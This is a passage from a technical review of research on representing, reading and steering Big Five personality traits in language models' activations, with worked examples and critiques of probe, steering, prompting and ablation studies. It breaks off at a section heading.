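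Allbert and colleagues calculated a separate vector for each of the 179 traits, interpreted several components, and built a chat interface in which users mix those components to design a personality. Frising and Balcells later described this work as positing "a single global personality direction", a claim the paper doesn't make. The misunderstanding may come from the research that Allbert and colleagues adapted, which argues for a single direction for refusing requests.

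Their neutral baseline could, however, make traits look more alike than they are. For example, one number in the activations might represent whether the model is playing a character, and another its extraversion. With the neutral state at (0, 0), an introverted prompt might move the model to (3, −1) and an extraverted one to (3, 1). Measured from neutral, these opposite traits have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the introverted point from the extraverted one gives (0, 2), which removes the role-playing component. Most later studies either contrast the two poles of a trait for this reason or use graded scores.

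The map by Allbert and colleagues shows how the trait prompts relate to one another inside the model. They did not use their vectors to score new text, so the map does not show how well a trait could be read from an ordinary reply.

### Scores for 406 fictional characters

Frising and Balcells wanted directions that capture degrees of a trait. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer the 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 characters from an online quiz that matches people with fictional characters. The model responded to one statement at a time and briefly explained each answer.

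The model disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" when answering as Tony Soprano, the mafia boss in *The Sopranos*, and mentioned his loyalty to family and friends. It strongly agreed when answering as Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*. Tony's ten extraversion answers total 37 out of 50 under the questionnaire's usual scoring rule, and his emotional stability score is only 17. The characters' scores fell within the range seen in about 300,000 human respondents.

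Answering the statements separately made some characters inconsistent. For example, Tony disagrees that he feels comfortable around people, giving the reason "I'm a private person". Seven statements later, he denies being quiet around strangers, giving the reason "I'm a people person".

Frising and Balcells then used the explanations as character descriptions. They put them in the model's instructions, told it to respond consistently with them, and asked it ten questions from Alpaca. Some questions invite a personal answer, such as "Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision." Others, such as a request for the three primary colours, leave little room for personality, although a smaller Llama model playing Tony answered that one with "Now, can we focus on something that actually matters?"

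At every layer they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, the average activation over the whole prompt, and the average over the reply. Only the reply average comes from the model's own words. The prompt average includes the character description, so a direction trained on it may partly track the statement "I'm a people person" rather than the statement's effect on what the model does.

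For each trait and layer, they then averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and used regression to predict the scores from the averages. They found that averaging stabilised the result and produced the same directions across different prompts. For a given trait, the regression directions also agreed reasonably well across the three versions of the activation.

SVD did much worse. At layer 18, its main direction was almost at right angles to the regression directions for the last token, and the main directions from different token positions were almost at right angles to one another. But the main directions for different traits tended to coincide. Frising and Balcells conclude that the direction of greatest variation contains no information about the traits, and they ask whether personality might have a shared, lower-dimensional structure. The overlap between traits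 is weak evidence for such a structure because SVD doesn't use the trait scores. Running it on activations from the same characters should give roughly the same direction for all five traits, whatever that direction represents.

### At most 41 scores

Trait totals on this questionnaire run from 10 to 50, so each trait has at most 41 different scores. After the averaging, each regression fits thousands of weights to at most 41 data points, which practically guarantees a perfect fit. Regression would fit the scores just as well if they were shuffled at random among the averages. A good fit to the training characters is therefore no evidence that the model represents the trait, which has to be tested on new material.

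The averaging also weakens regression's main advantage over the mean difference. In the example with the 20 texts, regression gave exclamation marks no weight because two of the texts broke the usual pattern. Averaging by score leaves only two points, (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8), so the two features always move together. The weights (1, 0) still fit, but so do (0, 1.25) and any others for which w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1. Standard software picks the shortest solution, about (0.61, 0.49), which points along (1, 0.8), the same direction as the mean difference. Forty-one averages contain more information than two, but those for scores near the ends of the scale may come from only one or two characters and so be noisy.

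Frising and Balcells tested their directions on new material, but not on characters left out of the regression. They used adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait, prompted the model to answer in keeping with each adjective, and projected the activation at the last token onto the trait direction. They measured the separation with ROC curves, which show how many high-end and low-end words score above each possible cut-off. The directions cleanly separated the two ends for all five traits, and did so best in the middle to late layers.

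This is real evidence, because a direction that only fitted noise in the 41 averages would not sort words it had never been trained on. But the test is easy for a method meant to capture degrees of personality, because the words name the trait outright and each only has to be placed at one end of the scale. Many of the words at the high end of agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability are also compliments, so a direction for "good" versus "bad" could also separate them from the words at the low end. A harder test would be to use the agreeableness direction to rank ten characters who are all equally competent and calm, and check whether the order is correct.

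Another problem is that Llama supplied both the activations and the trait scores, so a successful probe shows that the model is consistent with itself. If Llama's scores for Tony Soprano are wrong, the regression is still fitted to them. This matters mainly for testing whether Llama's notion of agreeableness matches the psychologists', rather than whether Llama has one. The descriptions also contain clues to who the character is, although Frising and Balcells had instructed the model to leave out identifying details. When they gave two of the descriptions to ChatGPT with GPT-5, its first guesses were Tony Soprano and Lady Mary Crawley of *Downton Abbey*, each with 95% confidence. The activations therefore contain such clues too, and the regression could use crime and aristocracy as stand-ins for traits.

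### Checking against human ratings

Visitors to the quiz that supplied the characters also rate characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used 77.4 million of these ratings, from 3.4 million people, to check a model's trait vectors against human judgement. They compared 385 scales, after removing unreliable data and scales that described things like occupation. They didn't measure the Big Five directly, but many of the scales describe similar qualities.

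For the human side of the comparison, the researchers calculated how strongly each pair of scales correlated across 2,000 characters. For the model, they had Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, respond to everyday situations in which people at the two ends of a scale would act differently. The instructions named a character along with the trait, for example Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". They used ten situations and five characters for each end of the scale, and generated three replies for each combination. An LLM judge removed replies that did not clearly express the intended end. To get the trait vector, they averaged the layer 20 activations over the words of the replies for each end, then subtracted one average from the other.

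Geng and colleagues then correlated the vectors with each other and compared these correlations with the human ones. For example, if people who seem brave also tend to seem loyal, the vectors for those two scales should be similar. Over roughly 74,000 pairs of scales, the correlation between the two sets was 0.77.

Some of that agreement may come from the choice of characters. For each end of a scale, Geng and colleagues picked the five characters whom people had rated most extreme. Scales that people rate similarly will often share characters, and this alone would make the model's vectors for those scales similar. To check, they reran the extraction without the characters' names. On the 220 scales that worked under every version of the prompt, the correlation was 0.635 without names and 0.775 with them. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the traits reached either figure. The correlation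 without names is the better estimate of what the model contributes by itself.

Word meanings could still explain much of this result. The model received the word "cunning", and Goldberg and Peabody found that people's judgements of how similar trait words are follow much the same pattern as their ratings of actual people. So Geng and colleagues also fed the model lines of dialogue from 256 characters whom they had not used to build the vectors, and projected the activations onto the trait directions. The resulting profiles agreed with the human ratings. The instructions in this test contain no trait words, and screenwriters and novelists wrote the lines, not the model. But the lines came from Wikiquote, a collection of memorable quotations, and the model may have learned to associate famous lines with their characters' reputations.

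### Reading the trait or reading the words

The probes that Blas and colleagues trained on "Yes" and "No" answers made no test errors, most likely because the answer word matched the label. A second set-up shows how much that word helped. They used the same 1,000 first-person statements for each trait, half expressing the trait and half its opposite, but asked the model to tell them about itself and filled in the whole statement as its reply. In both set-ups, they trained probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the rest.

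| What the model's filled-in reply contained | Share of probes with perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Yes" or "No" | 100% |
| The full statement | 0.60% |

The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and the shares also include probes for other characteristics, such as sadism and honesty.

The second row shows that the traits are hard to separate perfectly once the shortcut is gone, as one would expect with 1,000 varied statements, some of them ambiguous. It doesn't mean that the probes failed on full statements, since a probe that got 199 of a trait's 200 test statements right would not count as perfect.

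A researcher could remove the shortcut by using equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers that indicate the same trait. For example, "Yes" to "I love parties" and "No" to "I prefer to be alone" both describe an extravert. The probe would then have to combine the answer with the statement, because the answer word alone would not predict the trait.

Whole sentences contain subtler shortcuts, such as the word "party". One way to measure their influence is to train a second classifier only on which words occur in the text, without their order or the model's activations. If a probe doesn't beat this word-count classifier, its accuracy is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) made this comparison for warmth and competence, two broad dimensions on which people judge each other. It reports that the probes on activations beat the word-count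 classifier, and that the best probes were also more accurate than asking the models directly.

Another control is to reword the text and see whether the signal survives. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) applied it to directions from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks each activation down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of the Big Five, the researchers picked a feature that responded differently to high-trait and low-trait behaviour in the same situation, and then repeated the comparison with paraphrased text:

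| Trait | High–low gap, original text | High–low gap, paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 |
| Openness | 132 | 95 |

The features for agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion hardly depended on exact wording. The gap shrank by almost half for the neuroticism feature and by more than a quarter for the openness feature, so these two partly reflected phrasing.

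A probe meant to measure how strongly a text expresses a trait can also pick up what the text is about. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, trained probes to identify which of the five traits each of the 60 BFI-2 items belongs to. They tested on each item in turn after training on the other 59. In models from four families, accuracy rose steeply in the early layers, levelled off about a fifth of the way through the network and stayed high until the end. Models with 2 or 3 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones.

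These probes would give the same answer for "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet", because both are extraversion items. They detect the topic, which a model could encode without encoding a scale from introvert to extravert. The test was also easy. The BFI-2 has four items for each of its 15 narrower facets, so the training items included three that were closely related to each test item. The models had also been asked to name the trait, so it is less surprising that their activations contained the answer.

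The difference between topic and level may explain why studies disagree about where in the network personality appears. Harada and Hamada cite previous work that found personality signals mainly in the middle and upper layers when a model was writing in character. They suggest that models recognise a trait in earlier layers than they express it. The adjective test on Llama 3.3 70B, which required the model to take on the trait, fits this pattern.

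### Measuring a model's default personality

Once researchers have a direction from low to high extraversion, they can measure where a model's ordinary behaviour falls along it. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) call this method persona-vector neutral interpolation. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, they propose it as a replacement for questionnaires, whose scores can change a lot when someone rewords the questions.

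The model answers a set of open questions under three instructions: one that promotes the trait, one that suppresses it, and a neutral one. The researchers average the activations for each, which gives h₊, h₋ and h₀. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, rates the trait-promoting and trait-suppressing answers from 0 to 100, and the average ratings are s₊ and s₋. The position of the neutral activation between the two ends is

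c = (h₀ − h₋) · (h₊ − h₋) / ((h₊ − h₋) · (h₊ − h₋))

and the model's trait score is

score = s₋ + c × (s₊ − s₋)

With two numbers per activation, let h₋ = (0, 0), h₊ = (4, 2) and h₀ = (2, 3). Then c = (2 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (4 × 4 + 2 × 2) = 14/20 = 0.7. If the judge rated the suppressed answers 10 and the promoted ones 90, the neutral score is 10 + 0.7 × 80 = 66. The judge never rates the neutral answers. Their score depends only on how far along the line from h₋ to h₊ the neutral activation lies. Here the neutral activation is about 1.8 units away from that line, which is only 4.5 units long, so 66 is a fairly rough summary of its position.

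Ma and colleagues compared the method with two Big Five questionnaires and with judge ratings of free-form answers, using ten versions of the questions for each. Their extraversion results show the largest differences (the number after ± is the standard deviation across versions):

| Model | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judge ratings | Neutral interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
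| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0 ± 11.2 | 70.8 ± 14.9 | 37.0 ± 24.9 | 60.2 ± 5.9 |

Neutral interpolation varied least for every trait and every model, whether the researchers reworded the questions or the role-playing instructions. The difference was sometimes tiny. For Qwen's agreeableness, the standard deviation was 0.68 for neutral interpolation and 0.69 for the judge ratings.

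Low variation doesn't make a score correct, since a method that always returned 50 would have no variation. Mistral scores as the most extraverted of the three models on the short questionnaire and neutral interpolation, Llama on the long questionnaire, and Qwen on the judge's ratings. For Llama's neuroticism, the judge's ratings averaged 12, while neutral interpolation gave 32. If distance along the direction matched the judge's neuroticism ratings, those two numbers should be close, because the same judge sets the ends of the interpolation scale.

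The procedure itself probably accounts for some of the stability. The scores at the two ends come from a model made to exaggerate, so they are likely to stay near the extremes however the questions are worded. The method also limits c to between 0 and 1, so neutral answers at or beyond the trait-promoting end all get the same score, however much they vary.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's preferences can affect the absolute scores and that neutral behaviour may not lie on the line between the two ends. They claim only that the scores are more stable. They also derive theorems about how trait vectors combine, but these assume that a trait score changes almost linearly when the activations move slightly along the trait's direction. Testing that assumption requires moving the activations and observing what the model does.

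## Does adding a trait direction change what the model does?

Steering along a trait direction can change a model's answers a lot, but some directions that detect a trait well hardly change them. The effects are clearest when researchers compute the direction from whole statements, add it to every token of the reply, and ask for short answers about what the model would do in some situation. Other set-ups gave weaker effects, and researchers disagree about whether steering works better than telling the model which personality to adopt.

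### Choosing statements and telling stories

Frising and Balcells steered Llama 3.3 70B by adding their regression directions for extraversion to the activation of the last prompt token at every layer. They showed the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts ("I make friends easily") and five typical of introverts ("I have little to say"), and asked it to pick the five that suited it best.

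Adding a direction computed from averages over whole prompts moved the model steadily from choosing introverted statements to choosing extraverted ones as α rose. The changes came in jumps, because the model either picks a statement or doesn't. Directions computed from the model's replies gave more gradual but less reliable changes. Directions computed from the last prompt token and SVD directions did not steer reliably. The last-token result is surprising, because last-token directions had cleanly separated high-trait from low-trait adjectives in the reading test.

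Five of the ten statements were new, and the other five came from the questionnaire used for the trait scores. The test therefore partly reused the material from which the directions were derived.

The effect vanished when the prompt also described an extraverted character, and the model chose statements that fitted the description at every value of α. This is unsurprising for positive values, since a model that already picks the extraverted statements has little room to become more extraverted. The negative values are more informative because they steered the model away from extraversion, yet it still chose the extraverted statements.

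Steering barely changed the personality expressed in open-ended answers. When asked to describe a difficult decision, the model wrote about calming an upset friend at α = −0.5, taking a job in another city at α = 0, and choosing between music and a steady income at α = 0.5. A reader would find it hard to tell which story was meant to sound extraverted. Frising and Balcells judged these answers by reading them, without a numerical score, so they could have missed a small shift. They also suggest that personality may show only faintly in such stories, or that the task may override the steering.

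### Searching every layer and strength

Blas and colleagues ran a much larger search on 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families. They used the same 1,000 statements per trait as in their probing tests and computed six vectors at each layer. Four came from logistic regression, which finds a boundary between high-trait and low-trait activations, and each vector is perpendicular to its boundary. The regressions differed in how they penalised large weights and whether the boundary had to pass through the origin. The other two vectors were mean differences.

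The four probes and one of the two mean differences used activations from the "Yes" or "No" answers. The other mean difference used activations from full statements, such as "I like to see the best in others".

They then added each vector to the reply at one layer at a time and raised α in whole steps. They had scaled the vectors to the data, so a step is comparable across layers. They set no upper limit on α and stopped when the text got worse, as measured by a classifier trained to recognise acceptable English sentences. A search ended if the average fluency score fell below 95% of its unsteered value, or if more than 5% of the answers fell below 90% of that value. It also ended if the model repeated its answers word for word for three steps in a row.

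At every step the model answered a 120-item multiple-choice questionnaire and a set of situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and ask what the respondent would do. One example situation is seeing children throw rocks at a tied-up dog. GPT-5.1 wrote the situational tests from questionnaire items and everyday events. The model's answer to these had to begin with "I would" and could run to 64 more tokens.

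During the search, a small classifier rated the answers for each trait, because scoring every step with a large commercial model would have been expensive. Blas and colleagues counted how often each vector produced the strongest effect, and a tie counted for every vector involved.

| Vector | Wins on the questionnaire | Wins on situational judgment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, full statements | 47.3% | 89.5% |
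| Mean difference, "Yes" or "No" | 28.6% | 1.2% |
| Most successful of the four probes, "Yes" or "No" | 27.7% | 2.1% |

Blas and colleagues give two reasons for the result in the first row. The first is that mean differences point toward the average high-trait activation, whereas the penalty on a probe's weights can distort its direction. The second is that activations from full statements contain more of the statement's meaning. Their results support the second reason much better than the first. The mean difference from "Yes" and "No" answers did no better than the probes on the situational tests, even though it also points toward an average. They did not steer with probes trained on full statements, so the experiment can't show which method is better when both use the same activations.

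The small classifier may also have been biased towards the winner. Blas and colleagues trained it on the same statements that supplied the vectors, and it rated each answer without the situation as input, so an answer could score well just by sounding like those statements. They acknowledge this bias and used GPT-5.1 instead for their later comparison with prompting.

Steering often changed the classifier's scores a lot. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored about 3.7 out of 5 for conscientiousness without steering. The full-statement vector raised this score to 5.0 at layer 14 and lowered it to 1.4 at layer 13. No probe raised it above 4.1 or lowered it below 2.2. On the questionnaire, the same vector raised the score to 4.9 but lowered it only to 2.8, and several other vectors did about as well.

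Some traits were harder to raise than others. The best conscientiousness score was at least 4.5 in each of the 13 models that gave usable results, but the best neuroticism score ranged from 3.1 to 4.9. Which traits are hardest to raise may depend on the method, because *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) reports that conscientiousness and neuroticism were the most reliable traits to steer with features from sparse autoencoders.

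### Steering against prompting

Blas and colleagues compared their best vector with Personality Prompting, usually written P². This method puts a description such as "You are a very friendly and gregarious person" in the model's instructions. GPT-5.1 saw each situation and answer, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the answer expressed the trait. For each trait, the researchers combined the average rating when they tried to raise it with the average when they tried to lower it:

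score = raised rating + 6 − lowered rating

They averaged this over the five traits. If a method raises a trait to 4.5 and lowers it to 1.5, it scores 4.5 + 6 − 1.5 = 9. The maximum is 10. A method that changes nothing scores 6, because the two ratings are then equal. These are some of the results:

| Model | Mean difference | P² prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 8.7 |
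| Qwen3 8B | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.5 | 9.0 |

Steering worked better than the prompt in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. The prompt worked better in the two Gemma models at the bottom of the table. The smallest Gemma model produced only one valid steering result, so Blas and colleagues left it out of the later analyses.

The percentages understate the difference between steering and the prompt because a score of 6 effectively means no effect. In Olmo 3.1 32B, steering raised the score 2.5 points above that level and the prompt raised it 1.3, so steering had almost twice the effect. The gap was smallest in Llama 3.2 3B, where steering raised the score 2.6 points and the prompt raised it 2.3.

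Combining the prompt with the vector beat either method alone in 13 of the 14 models, with gains of 5.6% to 21.9% over the prompt and 3.3% to 26.7% over the vector. So a prompt and a vector can add to each other's effect when they push in the same direction. Frising and Balcells found no effect when they steered against a character description, but they used a different kind of vector, so it's unclear whether a stronger one would also have failed.

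Blas and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for every trait in every model but used one fixed, untuned prompt for each end of a trait, which favoured steering. The scoring favoured prompting, though, because GPT-5.1's instructions defined each trait by its facets, and many of the P² descriptions name the same facets. For example, the extraversion prompt and the scoring instructions both mention friendliness, gregariousness and assertiveness.

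### The effect of picking the best setting

When researchers try many settings and report the best, part of its lead may be luck. Suppose 300 combinations of layer and strength all have a true score of 4.0, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the best measured score will be about 4.3 on average. Neighbouring layers and strengths tend to give similar answers, so in practice the best score would be inflated by less.

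The usual remedy is to choose the setting on one set of questions and measure its effect on another, but Blas and colleagues chose the setting and made their comparison on the same situational tests. Switching scorers helps somewhat, because a setting that exploited a quirk of the small classifier would not necessarily get a high score from GPT-5.1. It doesn't help if the setting happened to suit those particular situations.

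Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Dosing* that choosing the best steering strength hardly inflated the results for three other characteristics: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They steered three models with mean-difference vectors and scored the answers from 0 to 100. The average best scores on all 20 questions were 41.9, 64.0 and 68.2. When they chose the strength on ten questions and tested it on the other ten, the scores were 43.5, 63.3 and 68.0.

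This makes it less likely that luck explains the whole advantage over prompting, but Jin and colleagues fixed the layer beforehand and varied only the strength. Blas and colleagues also chose among all the layers, which made a good result by chance more likely. Text quality may carry over less well than the effect. Jin and colleagues also steered the models with a controller they had trained, and Llama's text stayed above their coherence threshold on the new questions for only one of the controller's three characteristics.

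### How straight is the response?

Blas and colleagues tested whether equal steps in steering strength, α, changed a trait's score by roughly equal amounts. In each of 13 models, they took the best layer and strength for raising and for lowering each of the five traits, which gave 130 cases. In each case they measured the trait at ten equally spaced values of α, from zero to the best value, and fitted a straight line to the scores. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for.

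| R² of the straight line | Share of the 130 cases | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.95 | 47.69% | 62 |
| At least 0.85 | 89.23% | 116 |
| At least 0.75 | 96.15% | 125 |

The two lower thresholds are easy to pass. If the effect grew with the square of α, so that most of the change came near the end, R² at ten equally spaced points would be 0.93. If the trait didn't change for the first five points and then jumped to a new constant level, R² would still be 0.76. The 96% figure therefore shows that the trait generally changed in the intended direction as α rose, but it doesn't rule out a sudden switch. The 48% of cases with an R² of at least 0.95 are much better evidence of a nearly linear response.

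The fits also depend on the choice of best strength, because the range ends at the strength with the largest effect found and leaves out any larger strengths at which the effect levelled off or reversed. The results support the claim that the effect changes smoothly with strength up to a certain point. That is useful in practice, but it is a weaker claim than linearity at every strength.

The pushes were also large. In the conscientiousness example, the best α was 9 in both directions. One unit of α is half the distance between the high-trait and low-trait averages, so the researchers moved the activations by 4.5 times that distance, much more than conscientious and careless statements ordinarily differ. The experiment shows that a large push changes the answers, but not that the model's usual small movements along the same direction make it sound more or less conscientious.

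### A study that favoured prompting

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) instead found that prompting was the most effective method overall, while steering was better for fine control of intensity. Blas and Ferrara worked on that study and later, in a paper with Jia, claimed to overturn its result.

The findings conflict less than they appear to. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured personality with a multiple-choice questionnaire, a situational judgment test and a classifier trained on human essays. For extraversion in Llama 3.1 8B, adding a vector at a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on the situational judgment test and the classifier. Across all five traits, however, prompting usually worked better.

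They also tried stronger prompts, and the most effective one for extraversion included examples of text that expressed the trait. Blas and colleagues later used only the P² descriptions, so their results show that a well-tuned vector can beat a standard description, but not that it can beat the best available prompt. However, the prompt with examples pushed nearly all the extraversion answers on the situational test to 5 out of 5, leaving little variety.

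Whether prompting or steering works better can depend on how much loss of text quality a researcher accepts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues show this most clearly with emotions. In Llama 3.1 8B, their best prompt produced the intended emotion in 87.3% of open-ended answers, with an average fluency of 4.6 out of 5. Steering at every layer reached 92.4%, but fluency fell to 2.4. When they compared the methods on personality, they set each one to the widest range it could reach without reducing text quality.

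Blas and colleagues also limited the damage, but their fluency classifier checks whether sentences are acceptable English, not whether they make sense together. In one essay about *Finding Nemo*, most of the sentences are grammatical but don't make sense together. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards sadism for part of the essay, and the model turned Nemo's devoted father into a villain who enjoys his son's suffering. After another vector replaced the sadism vector, the model wrote that the villain "is eventually rescued by a fish who is a diver".

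### Why the results differ

The three studies differed in almost every part of the procedure:

| | Frising and Balcells | Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Blas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Regression on averages over characters | Mean differences and probes | Mean difference between full statements |
| Tokens | Last prompt token | All tokens | Every token of the reply |
| Layers | All | All, or a few in the middle | The best single layer |
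| Strength | −0.5 to 0.5 for the stories | Selected values for vectors of length 1 | Whole steps until fluency fell |
| Free-form output | Stories of several paragraphs | Answers to situations | Up to 64 tokens after "I would" |
| Scoring | Reading the answers | GPT-4o and an essay classifier | A small classifier, then GPT-5.1 |

The factor with the best direct evidence is the number of steered tokens. Blas and colleagues repeated their search while adding the vector to only every second, third or fourth token of the reply. Steering every token worked best, followed by every second token. The search could raise α to make up for the skipped tokens, but this didn't fully restore the effect.

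This result may explain why the stories in Frising and Balcells's experiment hardly changed. They altered only one position, before the reply began. Later tokens could draw on that position through the model's attention mechanism, but by the end of a story it was one of hundreds. In the forced-choice task, the model began choosing right after the altered token. Nobody has tested this explanation on their vectors.

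The choice of layers also matters. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering a small group of middle layers gave a better balance between effect and text quality than steering all layers. Blas and colleagues likewise found the strongest effects on situational tests near the middle of the network. Frising and Balcells saw no systematic difference between layers, but their effects on free writing were too weak for the comparison to be very informative.

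The evidence is mixed on which type of vector works best. *The Steerable Self* (ICML 2026) compared several methods on all five traits in small Llama models. Adding mean-difference vectors raised an LLM judge's average scores by about 25% at the best layer, and increasing the steering strength consistently increased the effect towards both ends of the traits. Steering with probe directions had no reliable effect. In work outside the Big Five, Jin and colleagues also got weaker effects from a direction that separated two classes of activations than from the mean difference.

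Banayeeanzade and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither method was consistently better. In one of their emotion experiments, the two methods used the same data, layers and strength, and produced the intended emotion in 74.5% and 74.6% of answers. When they trained the probe on the last token instead of the average over all tokens, the figure fell to 61.5%. So a probe direction can steer well, and which tokens the activations come from may matter as much as the formula applied to them.

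Frising and Balcells suggest that, for the regression directions, averaging over many different characters may have produced a personality that has little meaning within the model. They also suggest that a trait may need several directions or a curved path. They tested neither idea.

Blas and colleagues attribute the earlier result in favour of prompting to the narrow range of strengths tested. The best strength does vary widely between models. For emotions, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the best strengths between 3 and 9 in a large Llama model, and between 1,000 and 1,800 in a small Gemma model. Trying the same few values on both would miss the best strengths for at least one. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues must have searched very different ranges for different models to find these values. Blas and colleagues did not rerun their own vectors with the earlier, narrower set of strengths,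 so they haven't shown how much of the difference in results the range explains.

None of these experiments varied output length alone. A reply of at most 64 tokens that starts with "I would" has to state an action quickly and has little room to drift. In a long story, the plot and the need to stay consistent with earlier sentences may gradually outweigh the trait. Steering every token might also do more damage as a text gets longer. Both effects are plausible, but these experiments don't directly support either.

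The ranking of methods depends on the test. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also fine-tuned models towards a trait, which worked well on the questionnaire but poorly on tests of situations and writing style. Steering towards agreeableness made the model's tone warmer but didn't consistently produce the helpful commitments that score as agreeable on the questionnaire. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly reports that style cues are easy to steer but whole identities are not. Even the situational tests measure only what a model writes it would do, and an agent that can send emails or spend money might behave differently.

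### Why a good probe may steer badly

A probe's direction can steer badly even when later layers use it, and not only when they ignore it.

One reason is that a probe's direction may include a correction for something other than the trait. In an earlier example, the first number was extraversion plus the length of the reply, the second was the length alone, and regression gave the direction (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the activation lowers the second number by 1, which signals a shorter reply to later layers. It also raises the difference between the two numbers by 2, which signals more extraversion. A researcher who wanted only a more sociable reply may therefore get one that is also shorter. Adding the mean difference, (1, 0), raises extraversion by 1 and leaves the length unchanged.

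Another reason is that a probe can rely on a small, consistent difference rather than a large, variable one. Suppose one number in the model's activations is always 0.01 for extraverted text and −0.01 for introverted text, while another averages 5 and −5 but varies a lot within each group. A probe with no penalty on large weights can use only the first number and make no mistakes. If later layers respond mainly to the second number, adding the probe's direction will have little effect, while adding the mean difference will change that second number.

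The choice of layer may also matter. Frising and Balcells could read the traits best in the middle to late layers, whereas Blas and colleagues could usually steer them best near the middle. A trait may be easy to read near the end because the model has already prepared its next word, but by then few layers remain in which adding a direction can change the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, since *The Steerable Self* found that probe steering failed even though its best layers were the same as those for adding the mean difference.

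### Removing a direction

Adding a vector shows that the model's answers can respond to it. It doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when it plays an extravert without any intervention. Directional ablation tests this by removing the activation's component along the direction. For a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2, so

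h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The projection of the new activation onto v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so this direction no longer gives later layers any information about whether the character is sociable or shy.

Suppose a prompt makes a model act like an extravert. If ablating the extraversion direction makes it act normally again, with its grammar and knowledge intact, that is good evidence that the prompt works through that direction. If the model stays just as extraverted, it must have another way to produce the behaviour.

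In *The Steerable Self*, ablating the mean-difference direction produced no reliable shift in any of the small Llama models. The simplest interpretation is that the direction can influence the trait but isn't necessary for it. The model may store the same information in several directions, or later layers may rebuild what ablation removed.

Ablation can also fail because the model's ordinary answers have little component along the extraversion direction to remove. Researchers could avoid this by testing models that a prompt has already made clearly shy or sociable. Another problem is that zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. If shy text projects to 4 and sociable text to 6, setting both to zero pushes them far below the usual range. Replacing the projection with its average, 5, would avoid this. Removing random directions of the same length would then show how much of any change comes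 from simply disturbing the activations.

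## Are the five directions independent, and can they be combined?

Someone who wants a chatbot to be sociable, careful and calm has to steer three traits at once. The obvious way is to add the three directions. That works if steering one trait doesn't change the others, or changes them by a predictable amount that they can correct for.

Two directions are geometrically independent if they are at right angles, so that moving along one doesn't change the projection onto the other. Two traits are behaviourally independent if steering one doesn't change how strongly the model expresses the other. Researchers have found that steering one trait can have a large effect on another even when their directions are at exact right angles, and only a small effect when the directions overlap a lot. Combining traits has worked in a few tests, which cover only a small number of the possible combinations.

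### Removing the overlap between two directions

Suppose the extraversion direction is e = (1, 0) and the agreeableness direction is a = (0.5, 0.87). Both have a length of about 1, so their cosine similarity is approximately their dot product, 0.5. Adding 2e to an activation raises its projection onto the extraversion direction by 2 and its projection onto the agreeableness direction by 1.

The Gram–Schmidt procedure removes the overlap. It keeps e and subtracts from a the part that lies along e:

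a − (a · e)e = (0.5, 0.87) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.87)

Rescaled to length 1, the new agreeableness direction is (0, 1). Moving along it no longer changes the projection onto e, but it is no longer the direction found in the data, and its cosine with the original a is only 0.87. The result also depends on the order, because if the researcher had started with a, e would have changed instead. Symmetric orthonormalisation removes this dependence by turning both directions equally. The angle between them is 60 degrees, so each turns by 15 degrees and keeps a cosine of 0.97 with its original.

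The traits can still affect each other after this, because behaviour depends on what later layers do with the numbers. Suppose later layers calculate a reply's warmth as 0.5 × the first number + the second number. Adding e = (1, 0) then increases warmth by 0.5, even though e is at right angles to the new agreeableness direction. To avoid this, e would have to be at right angles to the later layers' weights, (0.5, 1). Comparing trait directions with one another doesn't reveal those weights.

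Later layers are also nonlinear. For example, a later layer might trigger a friendly greeting only once the first number passes some threshold, so the same push would have no effect on warmth in one conversation and a large effect in another.

### Why small cosines prove little

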